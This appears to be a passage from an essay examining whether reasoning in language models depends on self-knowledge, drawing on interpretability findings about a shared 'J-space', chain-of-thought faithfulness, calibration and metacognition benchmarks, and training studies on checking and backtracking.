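If choosing and reporting can depend on different parts of a network, multi-step reasoning might also be separable from self-report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the two are connected. They looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later, and called the collection of these patterns the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space contains only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up less than 10% of the model's internal activity.

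Researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. Many processes seem to read from the same store, as in the global workspace that Dehaene and colleagues describe in the brain.

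The J-space also determined what Claude reported about itself. After Claude silently picked soccer from a list of sports it could name, replacing the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern made it say it had been thinking of rugby.

Anthropic's researchers then removed the most active contents of the J-space throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But its performance on multi-step reasoning problems fell almost to zero, and it became worse than a much smaller model at summarising and writing rhymes.

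Removing what the model could report also removed its ability to reason. This supports the idea that reasoning requires widely available information, which is different from requiring self-knowledge. To count the legs, the model had to represent a spider, but it did not have to represent that it was thinking about a spider. The result also suggests that reasoning and self-report might occur together because both read from the same store, even if neither needs the other.

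To test whether higher cognition requires self-knowledge, researchers would have to remove only the J-space contents that concern the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues found some contents of this kind. For instance, "damn" and "failure" often appeared in the J-space when Claude failed to suppress a thought it had been told to avoid. The J-space exists before the training stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant, but some of these signs of self-monitoring appear only afterwards. A shared store can therefore develop before the model has a settled character to monitor. This is suggestive, but Anthropic's summary does not compare how well models reason with and without such self-monitoring.

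The method has limits, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary. It also selects patterns because they can lead to words, so we would expect the model to be able to report them. The new finding is that the model also uses them in reasoning. The comparison with the brain is only partial, because the brain's workspace sends information back to the processors that supplied it, while in these models information passes through the layers in one direction. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they discussed the findings with Lindsey over several rounds, and that the researchers revised their report partly in response.

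### Self-descriptions learned from people

Language models learn from text in which people constantly describe their thoughts, so they would talk about having beliefs and reasons even if they could detect nothing in themselves. This explains Gemini's claim to have read its poem aloud, and probably Claude's account of carrying the 1. It also means that a model's description may be accurate only because the model happens to use the same method as people. The best experiments avoid this problem by asking about things that no training text could reveal, such as an injection or a set of random weights.

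A more serious problem with using language models as examples of reasoning without self-knowledge is that they have learned how people use the concept of belief. A model can answer "Do you believe that Paris is the capital of France?" by considering whether Paris is the capital of France. Byrne thinks this is how people usually learn what they believe, and Shoemaker's George could do the same. Singh and colleagues set this kind of self-knowledge aside because their criticism concerns a special capacity to inspect internal states. So the models' failures at self-report mostly concern how they produce their answers, and do not show that a model cannot tell what it accepts. Shoemaker thought people need to know what they accept in order to revise their beliefs.

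Models may also have learned to reason from people who had self-knowledge. The proofs, arguments and corrections in their training text come from writers who could usually say what they believed and why. Perhaps only a creature with self-knowledge could have developed these methods, even if a machine can copy them without it. Self-knowledge might then be necessary for developing reasoning but not for continuing it, as with a patient who reasons by habits formed before an injury. This doubt doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which learned from its own games, but AlphaZero reasons about a much narrower range of things.

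### Written reasoning as a form of self-access

A model may get the self-knowledge it needs from its own chain of thought. If it writes that a number is even, and a few lines later writes that nothing in the problem guarantees this, it has identified and withdrawn one of its assumptions. Comșa and Shanahan's definition allows text to link an internal state to a self-report, so an accurate remark about the assumption could count as introspective. Lindsey's definition excludes it because the link runs through the model's output. Song and colleagues would ask whether the model can get more information from the text than another reader could with the same amount of computation.

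But the model may not need to treat the text as a record of its own beliefs, since it could find the same mistake in someone else's proof. A chain of thought can work like the notebook of Fricke's scientist, making earlier steps available for later ones.

The chain of thought is also an incomplete record. The planted hints show that something can determine the answer without appearing in the text, so a model that relied on its chain of thought to learn why it had chosen an option would sometimes be wrong. Not every inference requires writing, since Claude got from webs to spiders to eight legs without writing down the middle step. On longer problems, though, a model may depend on its written steps as a girl doing long division depends on the numerals on her paper. Removing the text would then take away the reasoning along with any self-access the text provided.

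## Self-monitoring and reasoning performance in language models

A model's chain of thought often includes comments on its progress. For example, the model may multiply two numbers, write that the result is too high, and go back to an earlier step. We would call this self-monitoring in a person, and models that do it often tend to reason well. Self-monitoring may be necessary for good reasoning, it may only help, or the correlation may be a coincidence. Researchers can investigate this by using training or instructions to change one capacity and seeing whether the other changes too.

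### How training produces checking and backtracking

Much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the program checks only the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of the solutions that reached the right answer. If solutions in which the model checks its own work succeed more often, it learns to do so more.

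In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why some models improve much more than others under this training. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similarly low level and received identical training, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

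The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: verifying results, backtracking from approaches that fail, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before training, and its scores rose as it verified and backtracked more. Reinforcement can only strengthen what already appears in successful solutions, so it has little backtracking to strengthen in a model that hardly ever backtracks. But Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, any of which might explain the gap.

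Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed the habits. After the reinforcement learning that followed, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. When the example solutions contained no reasoning, or only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough.

In another test, every example solution displayed the habits but reached a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after these examples as after correct ones. The examples may only have had to introduce the habits, because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded right answers. Llama learned to check from examples in which checking had not prevented a mistake, so it did not need to begin with an accurate sense of when it was wrong.

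This is good evidence that checking and backtracking cause improvement, though it comes from two small, older models and one game, Countdown. Other habits may help on other tasks. Training on Countdown strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two habits when the examples contained all four. Gandhi and colleagues also mention, but did not study, the habit of identifying what one already knows, which is closer to self-knowledge than any of the four.

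### Checking the work and knowing oneself

One of Qwen's checks, "8*35 is 280 which is too high", could apply to anyone's attempt. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of reasoning models' output, reports that most of their self-verification concerns logical validity, which also does not depend on who wrote the steps.

Later in its training, Qwen mostly stopped writing such remarks and tried one combination after another until one worked. It still had to compare each result with the target, but it became more like AlphaZero in that it no longer described its own work as succeeding or failing.

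Other kinds of control seem to require a reasoner to keep track of itself, for instance by noticing that it has tried something before or is getting nowhere. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović and Patel, 2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tends to keep returning to problem framings it has already explored, which keeps it from exploring new ones. Beyond a certain length, more reasoning could make its answers worse. R1's earlier attempts were all in its text, so it had the information it needed to move on but often failed to use it.

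If checking drew on self-knowledge, we might expect a model to handle its own bad thoughts at least as well as it judges bad thoughts from outside. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested both abilities. Most models very accurately identified uninformative and irrelevant thoughts as unhelpful. The researchers then inserted unhelpful thoughts into the models' own thinking during problem solving, and concluded that the models' ability to re-evaluate their thinking was "far from a general 'meta-cognitive' awareness". This suggests that a model can recognise a bad line of thought when asked about it and still have trouble abandoning it.

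Checking a written step therefore mostly involves knowledge of a text. It is metacognition in a broad sense and can include assessing reasons, as critical reasoning does.

### Better reasoning with worse self-assessment

A better test of self-knowledge is whether a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this by calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it assigns 70% confidence are right. It has good metacognitive sensitivity if it assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that was right 70% of the time and assigned 70% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated but have no metacognitive sensitivity.

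*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) summarises calibration research from before 2025, which had mixed results. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were reasonably well calibrated overall, but Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models were systematically overconfident when they stated their confidence in words. The models in these studies reasoned much less well than current ones, so the results leave open whether better reasoning brings better self-assessment.

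*Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues, collects several findings in which better reasoning did not come with better self-monitoring. Sha and colleagues found that long chains of thought improved performance but made it harder for models to assess their own answers. They also found that in some families of reasoning models, the smallest had better metacognitive sensitivity than the larger ones. However, all their tasks involved manipulating digits. Barkan and colleagues found that models could predict their own success better than chance, but that reasoning models were no better at this than other models. The survey also reports that DeepSeek-R1 could not detect the length of its own reasoning. This failure is not universal, since smaller models trained on R1's output did keep reliable internal estimates of how far through their reasoning they were.

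Distillation, which trains one model on reasoning text from another, has mixed effects. Sha and colleagues found that it reduced metacognitive sensitivity in small models. But in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), a study of medical questions, distillation made a model's answers more accurate and better calibrated, while the individual steps of its reasoning became less factual. Both before and after the training, steps containing words such as "maybe" were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps. The model could therefore still pick out its weaker steps, but it hardly used such words more often after its steps became less reliable.

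Moran and Whiting suggest why training on problems with checkable answers might not improve self-assessment. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns 0. This scoring rewards good reasoning but not expressing doubt. Some newer training methods also reward accurate confidence, so training could improve both reasoning and self-assessment.

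### Does a model know its own abilities?

A model might predict its successes from how hard questions are for language models in general. To find out whether a model's predictions also draw on information specific to itself, Moran and Whiting tested 20 models on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model whether it could answer a question under a given condition, such as without a paragraph of background information, and measured whether it could.

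Moran and Whiting then compared the models in pairs. If models know their own abilities, a model that answers yes when asked whether it can answer a question should do better on that question than one that answers no. The correlation between these predictions and performance, which can range from −1 to 1, averaged 0.037 for general knowledge questions, 0.025 for one set of mathematics problems and 0.072 for another.

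Even these small correlations may overstate the models' self-knowledge. A model that always replied no and never answered anything would appear to have very good self-knowledge compared with a competent one, even though its reply would be the same for every question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every set of questions except the second set of mathematics problems.

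That exception came from pairs in which only one model had training in reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before answering. In pairs where both models or neither had this training, confidence did not predict which model would do better.

Moran and Whiting set this method aside because they were looking for self-knowledge that does not depend on attempting the task. But attempting a task is a sensible way to find out whether one can do it, and it resembles how people learn what they believe, on Byrne's account. A model that uses this method gains accurate knowledge of its own ability by reasoning, so its reasoning cannot depend on already having that knowledge.

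Moran and Whiting also tested whether a model's self-assessments predicted its performance better than the average self-assessment of all the models. They asked GPT-4o 20 times whether it could solve each mathematics problem, then scored how well its answers separated its successes from its failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's own answers scored 0.63, while the average across all the models scored 0.74 at predicting GPT-4o's results. The people in Morris's study, by contrast, described their own choices better than strangers could.

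The models may have more information than their answers show. On three of the six sets of questions, a simple program that counted features of a model's reasoning about its confidence, such as the words "maybe" and "wait", predicted success better than the model's own verdicts did. Most of the study relied on a single yes or no per question, so a finer scale might show differences that it missed.

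### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions across six kinds of task, from learning invented words to comparing numbers. On five of the six, he asked the model after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether it would bet on being right. His main measure was the percentage of wrong answers a model withdrew minus the percentage of right answers it withdrew.

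Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best average difference, 39.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97% of its answers, and its difference was −1.0 points. DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly on four of the tasks but withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers. If withdrawing an answer shows doubt, R1 reasoned very well while doubting nearly all of its correct answers. But it may just have learned to be cautious when questioned. Cacioli acknowledges that his measure may reflect response style as much as monitoring.

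He describes the rankings for accuracy and monitoring as largely inverted, but the correlation between the two measures was 0.16, so they look roughly independent. The monitoring measure is also unreliable for accurate models, because they make few mistakes to withdraw. Sonnet's most striking result was a difference of 93 points on the number task, but it got 97.7% of the 88 questions right, so this figure depends on only two wrong answers.

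The battery tested two versions of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of which reasons at length before answering. The reasoning version ranked fourth for accuracy and the other twelfth, but the reasoning version's withdrawal difference was only 1.5 points, compared with 29.5 for the other. These two versions have more in common than models from different companies, so fewer other factors could explain the gap. DeepSeek's V3.2, which answers without extended reasoning, kept 97.8% of its answers on a task about confidence, while R1, which reasons at length, withdrew nearly all of its answers. Training a model to reason at length seems to affect how readily it keeps its answers, but not always in the same direction.

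On the sixth task, models chose whether to answer each question directly, take a hint first, or decline. A right answer earned full credit without a hint and half credit with one, and declining earned a quarter. Sonnet answered 98.6% of the questions directly, which Cacioli takes as a sign that it monitors its answers without using what it learns to plan ahead. But answering directly is the better choice whenever a model has more than a 50% chance of being right, and Sonnet's average score on the task was 91%, so it may have assessed itself correctly.

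### Training models to assess themselves

These comparisons show that good reasoning can accompany poor self-assessment, but better self-assessment might still improve reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe several attempts to train self-assessment but do not give the sizes of the gains. Chen and colleagues found that making a model better at verifying its own solutions also improved its reasoning. Kim and colleagues trained reasoning models to predict facts about their own upcoming solutions, such as their length and success rate. This significantly improved accuracy, including on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Yeom and colleagues used a model's own signals about whether its answers were correct, and improved both accuracy and calibration.

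These interventions are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing models, but they may have changed more than self-monitoring. A model that practises verifying mathematical solutions also practises mathematics, so Chen's result could come entirely from better mathematical ability, not self-knowledge.

Kim's training is harder to explain this way, because the length of a model's solution and its chance of success are facts about that model. Still, learning to predict them might mainly teach a model which problems are difficult. Researchers could test this by training one group of models to predict their own success and another to predict a different model's success on the same problems. If only the first group reasoned better afterwards, the improvement would depend on self-knowledge.

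Self-monitoring can also save computation. Zhao and colleagues trained models to estimate, before they began, how much further reasoning would help, which is a form of metareasoning. Xiang and colleagues monitored a model's text from outside for signs of reflection and stopped the model when it seemed to have reasoned enough. This shortened the reasoning by almost 35% with little loss of accuracy, and the model did not have to track its own progress.

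### Instructions to plan, monitor and evaluate

A simpler intervention is to tell a model to monitor itself. *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) tested this on two models with about 8 billion parameters,Qwen3-8B, which had special training in reasoning, and Llama-3-8B, which did not. The prompt told them to work in three phases described by the psychologist Ann Brown: planning, monitoring and evaluation. The study compared this prompt with a plain instruction and an ordinary request to think step by step.

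| Percentage correct | Llama, plain | Llama, step by step | Llama, three phases | Qwen, plain | Qwen, step by step | Qwen, three phases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 80.7 | 78.0 | 69.6 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Writing short programs | 64.6 | 69.8 | 66.5 | 74.9 | 85.3 | 79.4 |
| Correcting errors | 52.9 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 |

The three phases made Llama considerably worse at school mathematics but made almost no difference to Qwen. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that trying to follow the required format interfered with Llama's mathematics. On the other two tasks, both models did better with the three phases than with a plain instruction, but thinking step by step usually helped more.

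They also report that the three phases tripled the rate at which Qwen corrected its own mistakes, from 7 of 43 under the other instructions combined to 12 of 24. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Qwen corrected 3 of 12. These numbers are too small to establish how large the benefit is.

Volunteers compared Qwen's reasoning on the school mathematics and error-correction problems without knowing which instruction had produced which text. They judged the three-phase text more self-aware than the step-by-step text in 83% of comparisons, excluding ties. Yet Qwen's accuracy on each set of problems was less than one percentage point higher with the three-phase instruction, which suggests that a model can seem much more self-aware without reasoning much better.

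*Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) reports a more favourable result with Llama-3.1-8B. The model first rated the difficulty of a problem, then chose one of 20 strategies, solved the problem and scored its own solution. If the score was too low, it tried again, up to three times in all. This method solved 75.4% of 659 school mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% and 67.1% for two methods that check solutions without first assessing the problem, but it took 28% to 38% longer.

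This does not show that assessing difficulty caused the improvement. The 20 strategies, which came from the larger model GPT-4, may have helped by themselves. Oh did not test a plain instruction or repeat the experiment. In Elenjical's study, the older Llama-3-8B scored 80.7% on problems from the same collection with a plain instruction. Oh's model might therefore have done better without instructions to monitor itself, although the two studies used different settings.

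Oh also describes work by Stechly and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models did worse when they criticised their own solutions and improved only when a reliable external program checked those solutions. More detailed criticism did not help further. The improvement depended on the check being reliable, and the model did not have to perform it.

### Requirement, benefit or coincidence

Of the three, the claim that good reasoning requires self-monitoring has the weakest support. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 answered very accurately but did not treat their right and wrong answers differently, and models of similar ability showed little knowledge of their particular strengths. These models may still know what they accept, since the tests measured only whether they could judge their own performance. But the results count against the view that good reasoning requires judging one's own performance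 accurately.

Gandhi's experiments come closest to supporting the claim that higher cognition requires self-knowledge, because Llama improved little until it had learned to check its work and backtrack. Perhaps any system that solves such problems by trial and error must compare its results with its goal and be able to abandon a failed attempt. But it can do both without representing the attempt as its own.

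Checking is best described as a benefit, perhaps a large one for some problems. It is less clear that models also benefit from knowing about themselves. Kim's results suggest that they do, but the improvement may have come from learning more about the problems. Some models could be good at both reasoning and self-assessment by coincidence, since the two were nearly uncorrelated in Cacioli's battery. Another possible explanation is that self-knowledge depends on reasoning, as it did in the reasoning models that solved a problem to find out whether they could solve it. The two would then occur together even if reasoning did not depend on self-knowledge.
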